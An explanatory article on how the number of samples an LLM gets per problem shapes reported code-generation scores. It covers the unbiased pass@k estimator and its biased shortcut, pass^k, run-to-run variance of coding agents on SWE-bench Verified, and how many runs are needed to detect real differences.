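# How the sampling budget changes reported results for LLM code generation

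## What a sampling budget is and why it changes the score

A large language model (LLM) can write a working program from a description in plain English. Given the same description twice, it will often write two different programs, and one may work while the other fails. Researchers who measure how well a model codes must therefore decide how many tries it gets at each problem, which is called the sampling budget. The reported score rises with this budget.

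The best-known demonstration involves Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample, meaning one complete program, per problem. It solved 70.2% with 100 samples per problem, when a problem counted as solved if any sample worked. The model, problems and tests were the same both times, and only the sampling budget changed.

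A table in the same paper gives the second figure as 72.31%, and reports 46.81% for ten samples. The paper is also unclear on whether a setting called temperature, explained below, stayed fixed. One caption gives 0.8 for every sample, while the text recommends a low value for one sample and a high value for 100. If the temperature did vary, the gap is still real, because holding it at the high value would have lowered the one-sample score and left the 100-sample score unchanged.

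### How a benchmark reaches a verdict

A code benchmark is a fixed collection of problems, each with a statement and tests. In HumanEval, the statement is the first line of a Python function and a short comment saying what the function should do, such as adding one to every number in a list. The model writes the rest. Evaluation software then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host computer, and checks its outputs against the expected ones. A program must pass every test to count as correct.

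Older evaluations compared a program's text with a reference solution. This works badly because programmers can write the same correct function in many ways. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes a task to remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string. Every solution from the paper's best model deleted all occurrences, and every one passed because no test string contained the letter more than twice. The researchers then wrote harsher tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the normal tests but only 29 under the harsher ones, so roughly 12% of its apparent successes were false. A larger sampling budget makes this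 problem worse because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

Some systems may also run tests, called public tests, while they work. The evaluators keep back other tests, called hidden tests, for scoring.

### Why the same model writes different programs

An LLM writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software running it picks one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature controls how strongly it favours them. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the chance of picking it is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose two tokens have chances of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.8 the split is about 62 to 38, and at 0.2 it is 88 to 12. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

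In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same program, although in theory it should. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) lists floating-point rounding, parallel computation and request batching among the causes. A single changed token can alter everything generated after it.

How much extra samples help depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Chen and colleagues give the chance that one Codex sample passes for three HumanEval problems. It is 0.9 for the list problem above, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for unscrambling a string whose letters have been rotated in groups of three. With 100 independent samples, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two at least once and has about a 39% chance of solving the third. A bigger budget therefore helps most on problems that the model can solve but rarely does,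 and it doesn't help at all where the chance is zero.

The best temperature also depends on the budget. For a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for one sample and 0.8 was best for 100. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps when only one of the hundred has to pass. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a different model, where higher temperatures overtook lower ones within ten samples.

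### Where pass@k comes from

The standard score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k independent samples passes all the tests, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample passes. A stricter score, pass^k, is the chance that all k samples pass. Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples takes some care.

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which is about translating pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program, into C++. *SPoC* does not use the name pass@k. It reports a "success rate at B", where B is the number of trials and each trial allows one call to the compiler and one run on the public tests. On problems held out from training, the top-ranked translation alone succeeded 17.8% of the time, while the basic search succeeded 26.5% of the time with 10 trials, 32.5% with 100 and 39.1% with 3,000.

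The two measures differ despite the shared credit. The 2019 system had to output one final program, and only that program was run on the hidden tests. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the k samples passes, as if someone who already knew the tests had picked the sample. Pass@k therefore measures the share of problems for which the samples include a correct program, and finding that program without the hidden tests is a separate task. A stricter score, n@k, also measures this selection, because the system draws k samples but may submit only n of them to the hidden tests.

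The sampling budget can be easy to miss in a headline score. Austin and colleagues say in their abstract that their largest model can solve 59.6% of the problems in MBPP, their own benchmark. That figure counts a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passes. Only about 17% of the individual samples passed, which is closer to pass@1, and many of the solved problems had just one or two correct samples.

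### Ways to spend a budget, and ways to count it

Ten attempts at a problem can mean ten independent samples from the same prompt. They can also mean one sample followed by nine repair rounds, in which the model receives a failed program, usually with an error message or a failing test, and has to correct it. Independent samples can run in parallel, while repairs must run one after another. A bad first program can mislead the model in later repair rounds, but each round gives it information that it wouldn't have when generating a fresh sample. Blind resampling falls between the two methods because the system detects a failure and tries again from the original prompt, without showing the model what went wrong. Many systems mix these methods, and whether repair is worth the computation it uses has to be tested by experiment.

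The usual labels do not always show how many attempts a model had. In one part of the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) lets the model write a program and, if it fails, shows it the error and allows one correction. The paper reports the combined result as "Pass@1", although the model had two attempts at the problems it failed the first time.

The unit of counting matters as much. Suppose a system draws ten samples, finds that all ten fail the public tests, repairs each one once and submits the program it ranks highest. It has used twenty attempts, twenty model calls and one submission. Each repair would use more tokens than an initial sample, because the repair prompt also contains the failed program. The price would depend on the model, and ten samples from a small model may be cheaper than one from a large model. A batch of samples run in parallel may take little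 longer than a single sample.

Kulal and colleagues counted trials so that results from different computers would be comparable. When one of their methods made extra compiler calls to locate an error, they included those calls in the same budget.

Even a sampling budget of one attempt can involve a lot of computation when the LLM is an agent, meaning that it runs commands and edits files over many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent attempts at software problems, which used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls in total. That is roughly 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per attempt, and a results table would still list one such attempt per problem as pass@1.

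### The benchmarks and where they stand in late 2026

Chen and colleagues count an average of only 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 Python tasks meant for beginners, 500 of them set aside for testing. Each task has three tests for checking solutions, and the standard prompt shows the model all three.

HumanEval and MBPP both have extended versions, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built HumanEval+ by keeping the original problems and automatically generating new inputs, which brought the average to 764 tests per problem. Pass@k fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on k, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT overtook it. MBPP+ has 378 tasks with an average of 105 tests each, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). It had 399 tasks until April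 2024, when EvalPlus, the project that maintains both extended sets, removed some broken ones and told users to expect pass@1 to be about four points higher. MBPP+ scores from before and after that change are not comparable, even if they used the same sampling budget.

APPS is larger and harder. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 introductory, interview and competition problems from programming websites. Half are for testing, and these average 21.2 tests each. LiveCodeBench also draws on programming contests but records each problem's release date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. Its first 511 problems date from May 2023 to May 2024, so they are too old to serve that purpose for current models.

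*SWE-bench* (2023) tests models on whole software projects rather than single programs. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on a reported bug or feature request that the developers had since resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that failed before the fix without breaking tests that already passed. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run, chosen by several rules, including that the fix touch only one file. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that they judged clear and fairly tested.

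Most of these benchmarks have little left to measure in the strongest models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scores on HumanEval and MBPP reached about 95% by 2024–2025. It also reports that scores rose from 1.96% on SWE-bench in October 2023 to 95.0% on its Verified subset about thirty months later. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% on Verified by September 2026. Kadam also considers HumanEval+ near its ceiling for the strongest models and probably contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions are in training data.

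High scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Reviewers examined 138 of the 500 problems, which an earlier model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A system scoring 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Some of that may be good guessing, but OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce fixes or problem details from memory. The scores also reflect different sampling budgets, since SWE-bench's leaderboard for Verified lists simple agent loops alongside systems that make several attempts and review them.

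Flawed tests and memorised answers do not fully explain the results. OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor it recommended. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks on a cleaned version of that benchmark. Open-weight, smaller and cheaper systems score between 52.9% and 88.2% on the cleaned version's hard subset.

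A larger sampling budget can help only on problems where the first attempt fails. A model that solves 97% of a benchmark in one attempt can gain at most three percentage points, whereas Codex in 2021 could gain more than seventy. Much of the evidence on sampling budgets therefore comes from older or weaker models, and a current frontier model would gain less on the same problems.

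## Calculating pass@k from a limited number of samples

If a model has probability p of solving a problem with one sample, it has probability (1 − p)^k of failing k times in a row, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators never know p, so they must estimate pass@k from the number of samples they generated, n, and the number that passed, c.

The simplest method is to draw k samples per problem and record whether any passes. Chen and colleagues point out that this can have high variance, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no, which another k samples might reverse. They instead drew 200 samples per problem and used the same samples to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

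### Counting the subsets that contain a success

Suppose two of ten samples pass and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten. In 56 of them, all five come from the eight failed samples. The other 196 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 196/252, or about 0.778.

The general formula does the same count. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

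estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples failed, every subset of size k contains a success, so C(n − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 1. If no sample passed, the estimate is 0. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary pass rate.

The evaluator applies the formula to each problem and then averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that averaging the pass rates first gives a different answer. For example, if a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its pass@2 is 0.5, because a second sample changes neither result. Putting its average pass rate of 0.5 into 1 − (1 − p)² would give 0.75.

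### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. Any k of the n samples, chosen before looking at the results, have a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of including a success, which is pass@k. The estimator is the share of all subsets of size k that include a success, so its average is also pass@k, and it is therefore unbiased. This is true even though the subsets overlap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other.

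Chen and colleagues prove the same result with algebra. The number of passes c follows a binomial distribution, so the average of the failure term is

Σ [C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to n − k

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k samples, and these add up to 1. The average of the failure term is therefore (1 − p)^k, as it should be.

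The method needs n to be at least k, since it is impossible to choose ten samples from five. No other formula removes this requirement. With a single sample, any formula has one value for a pass and another for a failure, so its average is a linear function of p. Pass@2 is 2p − p², which no linear function matches for every p. The same argument applies to any n below k. The scoring script in *human eval*, the official software for HumanEval, therefore skips any k larger than the number of samples.

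Evaluators who can't generate k samples per problem have to extrapolate, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, do this by assuming that the problems' success rates follow a common distribution, so that results on one problem inform the estimates for the others. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the actual success rates. Explicitly allowing for problems that the model never solves helped in one of their settings, where many success rates were close to zero.

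### Computing it without huge numbers

C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10⁵⁸, and dividing one number of that size by another can cause rounding errors. Chen and colleagues avoid this by cancelling the common factors first. What remains is a product of c fractions:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For two passes in ten samples and k = 5, the product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), or 0.222, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.778 again. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation never produces a large number. If there are fewer than k failures, the code skips this calculation and returns 1.

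### The shortcut and its bias

Substituting the observed pass rate c/n into the original formula gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which underestimates pass@k on average.

The smallest example has two samples, k = 2 and a true success rate of 0.5. The true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. Three outcomes are possible:

| Samples that pass | Probability | Unbiased estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
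| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The two formulas differ only when exactly one of the two samples passes. The unbiased estimator then gives 1 because the pair includes a success. The shortcut gives 0.75 because it amounts to drawing twice from the pair and putting the sample back after the first draw, which picks the failed sample both times in a quarter of cases. Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as drawing k samples with replacement from the n available.

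The bias is always downward when k is at least 2, unless the model always passes or always fails. *The Retry Tax* (2026) attributes this to the shape of the curve, which flattens as the pass rate rises. In the example, two passing samples raise the shortcut's estimate from 0.75 to 1, while two failing samples lower it to 0, so the gains are too small to make up for the losses.

For two passes in ten samples and k = 5, the shortcut gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.778. Either figure could be nearer the true pass@5. The shortcut is exactly right if the model's true success rate is 0.2, and the unbiased estimator is right if the rate is 0.26, and a model with either rate could easily pass two times in ten. To measure an estimator's bias, one has to fix the true rate and average the estimates over all the results that the evaluator might have seen.

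The next table does this for a true rate of 0.2 and k = 5, where the true pass@5 is 0.672. The last column gives the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate for a single problem, using a formula derived by Milletarì and Kundu.

| Samples drawn (n) | Average of shortcut | Average of unbiased estimator | Standard deviation of unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.522 | 0.672 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.672 | 0.29 |
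| 25 | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.664 | 0.672 | 0.08 |

The shortcut's bias shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Chen and colleagues found in their appendix that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k, and they warn that "results can seem better with more samples". In the table, if two teams tested the same model, the one that drew 10 samples would report 0.594 on average and the one that drew 100 would report 0.664, a difference of seven points. Published studies often differ in n, so this bias could easily distort a comparison.

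The shortcut's one advantage is that its estimates vary slightly less. At n = 10 in the table, its typical error on a single problem (root-mean-square) is 0.284, against 0.289 for the unbiased estimator. But a benchmark score is an average over many problems, so chance errors largely cancel out while a consistent underestimate remains. Over 164 problems like this one, chance would move either score by only about 0.02, and the shortcut would still be 0.08 too low.

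*QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, presents the shortcut as the direct formula for pass@k and rejects it for "excessive variance", but the shortcut's fault is bias. The paper still uses the right estimator, with n at least twice k.

### What extra samples buy

When n equals k, there is only one subset, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. The estimator is still unbiased, but it is at its least precise. *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark for code that describes hardware, reports both pass@1 and pass@5 from five samples per design. Its pass@1 averages five results for each design, while its pass@5 uses only one yes-or-no result.

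Drawing more than k samples helps because it creates more subsets of size k that overlap little. With k = 5 and n = 10, two random subsets share 2.5 samples on average, so whether they pass often depends on the same samples. With n = 100, they share only 0.25 on average. In the table, doubling n from 5 to 10 cuts the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.29. After that, halving it takes about four times as many samples. If all 164 HumanEval problems were like this one, the standard error of the overall score would be 3.7 percentage points with five samples per problem and 0.6 with 100.

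Estimating pass@k takes far more samples when successes are rare. Codex had a 0.005 chance per sample of solving the string-unscrambling problem described earlier, so its true pass@100 there was about 0.39. With 200 samples, the estimate is 0 if none passes, which has a 37% chance of happening, 0.5 if one passes and 0.75 if two pass. As Milletarì and Kundu stress, an estimate of 0 does not show that the true success rate is zero. The estimated standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because the variance formula also gives zero when the observed pass rate is zero.

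### When the samples are not independent

The proof assumes that every sample has the same chance p of passing, regardless of whether the others pass. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that using one model and one prompt for every sample does not violate this assumption. The samples may all contain the same mistake, but that only means p is low.

Agents need more care because an earlier attempt can leave behind files or notes that affect the next one. To avoid this, *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, describes a protocol in which each of three attempts starts with a fresh environment and an empty history, and receives no feedback from the others. The evaluators replace an attempt only if the infrastructure failed. Refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures, since rerunning them would give the agent extra attempts that the score doesn't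 account for. Even a full reset may still not be enough, as *The Retry Tax* cautions that resetting the prompt and workspace does not prove that the model provider has cleared its caches.

Repair rounds break the assumption that attempts are interchangeable, because each repair depends on the failures before it. A third repair can't be treated as a first attempt, and a random subset of the attempts doesn't represent a sequence the system would produce. *The Retry Tax* concludes that evaluators must score such attempts in the order they happened or model the whole sequence.

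Some search methods also produce related samples. PlanSearch, introduced in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), generates all its samples for a problem in one connected search. Its developers acknowledge that this biases the estimator in theory, but they expect little effect in practice because their main results use k = 200. That expectation is reasonable if k covers most of the samples in the search, since the score then mostly reflects whether the search found a solution. It is less convincing for small k, because five programs picked from a large search may differ from those produced by a search limited to five.

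Samples can also become correlated by accident. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists request batching and changes to the model during data collection among the causes. It estimates that n samples with correlation ρ are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.05 reduces 200 samples to the equivalent of about 18.

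### Counting unit tests as samples

A more basic mistake is to let n be the number of unit tests instead of the number of samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) illustrates the error using two invented agents that each submit one program. The first program passes 4 of 10 tests and the second passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40%. Treating the tests as samples, with k = 5, gives the first agent a score of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5), or 0.976. The second agent scores 1.000 because its three failed tests are too few to fill a subset of five.

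Both scores are meaningless. Each program failed some of its tests, so it counts as one failed sample (n = 1, c = 0). The estimated pass@1 is therefore 0 for both agents, and pass@5 cannot be estimated from one sample. The tests are also far from independent, because they all check the same program.

Jiang and colleagues report that, in synthetic data, the mistake inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97, turning true values of 0.00 to 0.12 into 0.96 to 0.98. They simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks, drew the share of tests passed from a probability distribution, and counted an attempt as successful if it passed at least 95% of its tests. The size of the inflation depends on those choices, so it is weak evidence of how wrong any real leaderboard is.

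The paper describes the mistake as current practice but documents it only in the code of CodeBench, the researchers' own framework, and names no outside benchmark that makes it. The researchers ran a real agent once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. This result is a good reason not to treat the share of tests passed as a success rate, but it doesn't show that anyone has put test counts into the pass@k formula.

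## How much scores vary from one run to the next

Most papers on coding agents report pass@1 as the share of problems the agent solved in a single run. This figure is right on average, but a second run would solve a somewhat different set of problems and usually give a different score.

### Two sources of error

An agent may by chance do better or worse from one run to the next (rerun error), and the benchmark may happen to contain problems that suit it (problem-choice error). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise.

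Suppose a benchmark has N problems and the agent solves problem i with probability pᵢ. One attempt scores 1 or 0, and its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest for a problem the agent solves half the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. If attempts at different problems are independent, the standard error from rerunning the benchmark is

rerun error = √(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N)

For the other error, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar problems. A different draw would have given a different average difficulty, so

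problem-choice error = √(variance of pᵢ across problems / N)

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared rerun error and the squared problem-choice error. Averaging K runs divides the squared rerun error by K but doesn't change the problem-choice error.

Take an agent that always solves 100 of 500 problems, never solves 250, and solves the other 150 half the time. Its pass@1 is 35%. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.075 and the variance of pᵢ is 0.1525, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

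| Runs averaged | Rerun error | Problem-choice error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

About 95% of single runs would score within 2.4 points of 35%. The margin for estimating how the agent would do on other problems of the same kind is 4.2 points, and a hundred runs would only reduce it to 3.4.

When comparing how many SWE-bench Verified tasks two agents solve, the margin of error only needs to include rerun error. For a claim about fixing bugs in general, it must also include the error from the choice of tasks. Even the combined margin understates the uncertainty for SWE-bench, because its tasks come from only 12 projects. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be much larger than the simple formula gives.

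Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They ran 16 models five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the margin for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because a model typically got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The researchers recommend doing two or three runs and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. Reruns would help more at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more moderately difficult problems.

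They also warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 separate problems. On their data, doing so gave a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the original 99.

### Ten runs each of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' scores on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified vary from run to run. They tested Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B trained further on software tasks; and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The researchers wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have trained on it. DeepSWE-preview had trained on the second, R2E-Gym.

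The study ran every combination at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, each a full record of one attempt. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
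| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A team that ran it once could have published either figure, and many papers claim improvements of less than five points.

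Temperature 0 did not make the runs repeatable, and it never reduced the standard deviation. The apparent increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a paper on web development agents, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 differed on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because it can turn rerun error into problem-choice error. If a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time, temperature 0 makes it always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Its score then stays the same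 between runs but depends much more on which questions were chosen.

For a given pass@1, rerun error is largest when every problem is equally likely to be solved. This limits it to at most 2.2 points on a benchmark of 500 problems, and to 0.8 points at a score of 97%, about where the best systems now stand on SWE-bench Verified. Actual values can be far lower. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs of a newer agent on the same benchmark, with scores between 79.6% and 80.6% and a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), three agents run five times each on part of SWE-bench Pro had standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points.

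The limit also casts doubt on one figure in the table. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 has a standard deviation of 1.8, close to its limit of about 1.9. Either its success rate was nearly the same on every problem, which is implausible, or the ten runs were unusually spread out by chance, or something such as server conditions affected whole runs at once. Wang recommends calculating the variance on each problem and averaging the results, instead of comparing overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-problem estimate.

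### Where two runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories for the same problem to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the ninth and 32nd tokens. In every case, the trajectories diverged within the first 1% of their length.

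In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in Django, a Python web framework, easier to loop over. Two runs at temperature 0 produced identical output for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in only one file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, causing a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

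The example shows how a trivial difference between runs can lead to opposite results, but not how often this happens. Two runs can also differ in wording at the fifth token and still produce the same fix. The researchers expect longer tasks to increase the variation, which is plausible, but they did not vary task length to test this.

### How many runs a difference needs

Suppose two agents differ by Δ points in true pass@1 and each has a standard deviation of σ between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs each agent needs as

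n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ)²

Here z₁ sets the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting one that does. For the usual 5% risk and 80% chance, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the formula becomes about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the experiment.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
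| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a one-point difference with 36 runs of each agent would take roughly 15 billion tokens, at the experiment's average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt.

These numbers include only the error from rerunning the agents, so they can be used to judge whether one agent is better on these 500 problems, but not on similar problems in general. Miller's version of the formula covers the general case by adding the error from the choice of problems. It compares the agents problem by problem, which cancels out much of the effect of problem difficulty, because the same problems tend to be hard for different agents.

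How much cancels depends on how alike the agents are. For two agents like the one in the worked case, with a correlation of 0.9 between their success rates across the 500 problems, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 5.3 points with one run each, 2.7 with ten runs each and 2.2 with unlimited runs. A two-point lead is below that limit, so no number of runs would reliably show that it extends to other problems, although nine runs may be enough to establish it on SWE-bench Verified itself.

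Reruns help more when the agents being compared are similar, because more of the error from the choice of problems cancels out. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and found that, on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of problems added about a sixth as much error to the difference in scores as run-to-run variation did. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that reruns add little precision to a single model's score, where the error from the choice of problems does not cancel.

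### Pass^k and what the three scores tell a user

An average score does not show whether an agent solves the same problems each time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to measure this. If c of n attempts at a problem succeeded, the unbiased estimate for that problem is

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

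The share of subsets of k attempts that contain only successes estimates the chance that k attempts all succeed. The pass@k estimator instead counts subsets with at least one success. For a problem with seven successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the first estimate is 21/252, or 0.083, while the estimated pass@5 is 1.

Milletarì and Kundu show that estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives a result that is too high on average. With two attempts, k = 2 and a true success rate of 0.5, the estimate averages 0.375, but the true pass^2 is 0.25. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is too low on average.

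For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Each figure suits a different user:

- Someone who runs the agent once and accepts the result should look at the 34.4%.
- The 52.9% is for someone who can run it five times and recognise a correct fix, for instance because they have thorough tests. Without a way to recognise it, they will get less.
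- Someone who needs the agent to succeed on all five attempts at the same problem, as in an unattended process that repeats a task, can expect that on only 15.5% of problems.

If every problem had a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some problems reliably and others almost never. Devstral-2 in nano-agent is more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

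The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but its results section gives that figure as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. For DeepSWE-preview alone, the gap between the best case (pass@5) and the worst case (pass^5) is 37.4 points.

*SWE-agent* (2024) ran its agent, also called SWE-agent, six times with GPT-4 on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. The scores were very stable, between 17.33% and 18.67% (52 to 56 problems). Together, though, the six runs solved 98 different problems (32.67%), so each run missed more than 40 problems that another run solved.

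SWE-agent's six scores were stable partly by luck. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals pass@2 minus pass@1, so anyone with those two scores can work out the rerun error. SWE-agent's pass@2 was 23.89% and its pass@1 was 17.94%, which implies a rerun error of about 1.4 points. The six scores had a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, so a reader who used them to estimate the noise would have badly underestimated it. If the attempts were independent, there was roughly a 2% chance of the scores being this close.

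### A Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose dropping pass@k as a way of ranking models. They start by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each problem, and then update this assumption with the results. After c successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

A model that fails a problem ten times out of ten gets an estimated success rate of 1/12, or about 8%, rather than a falsely certain zero. The overall score is the average of these estimates over all problems, reported with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the assumptions. The researchers advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method can also handle partial credit and use results from an earlier version of a model as its starting point.

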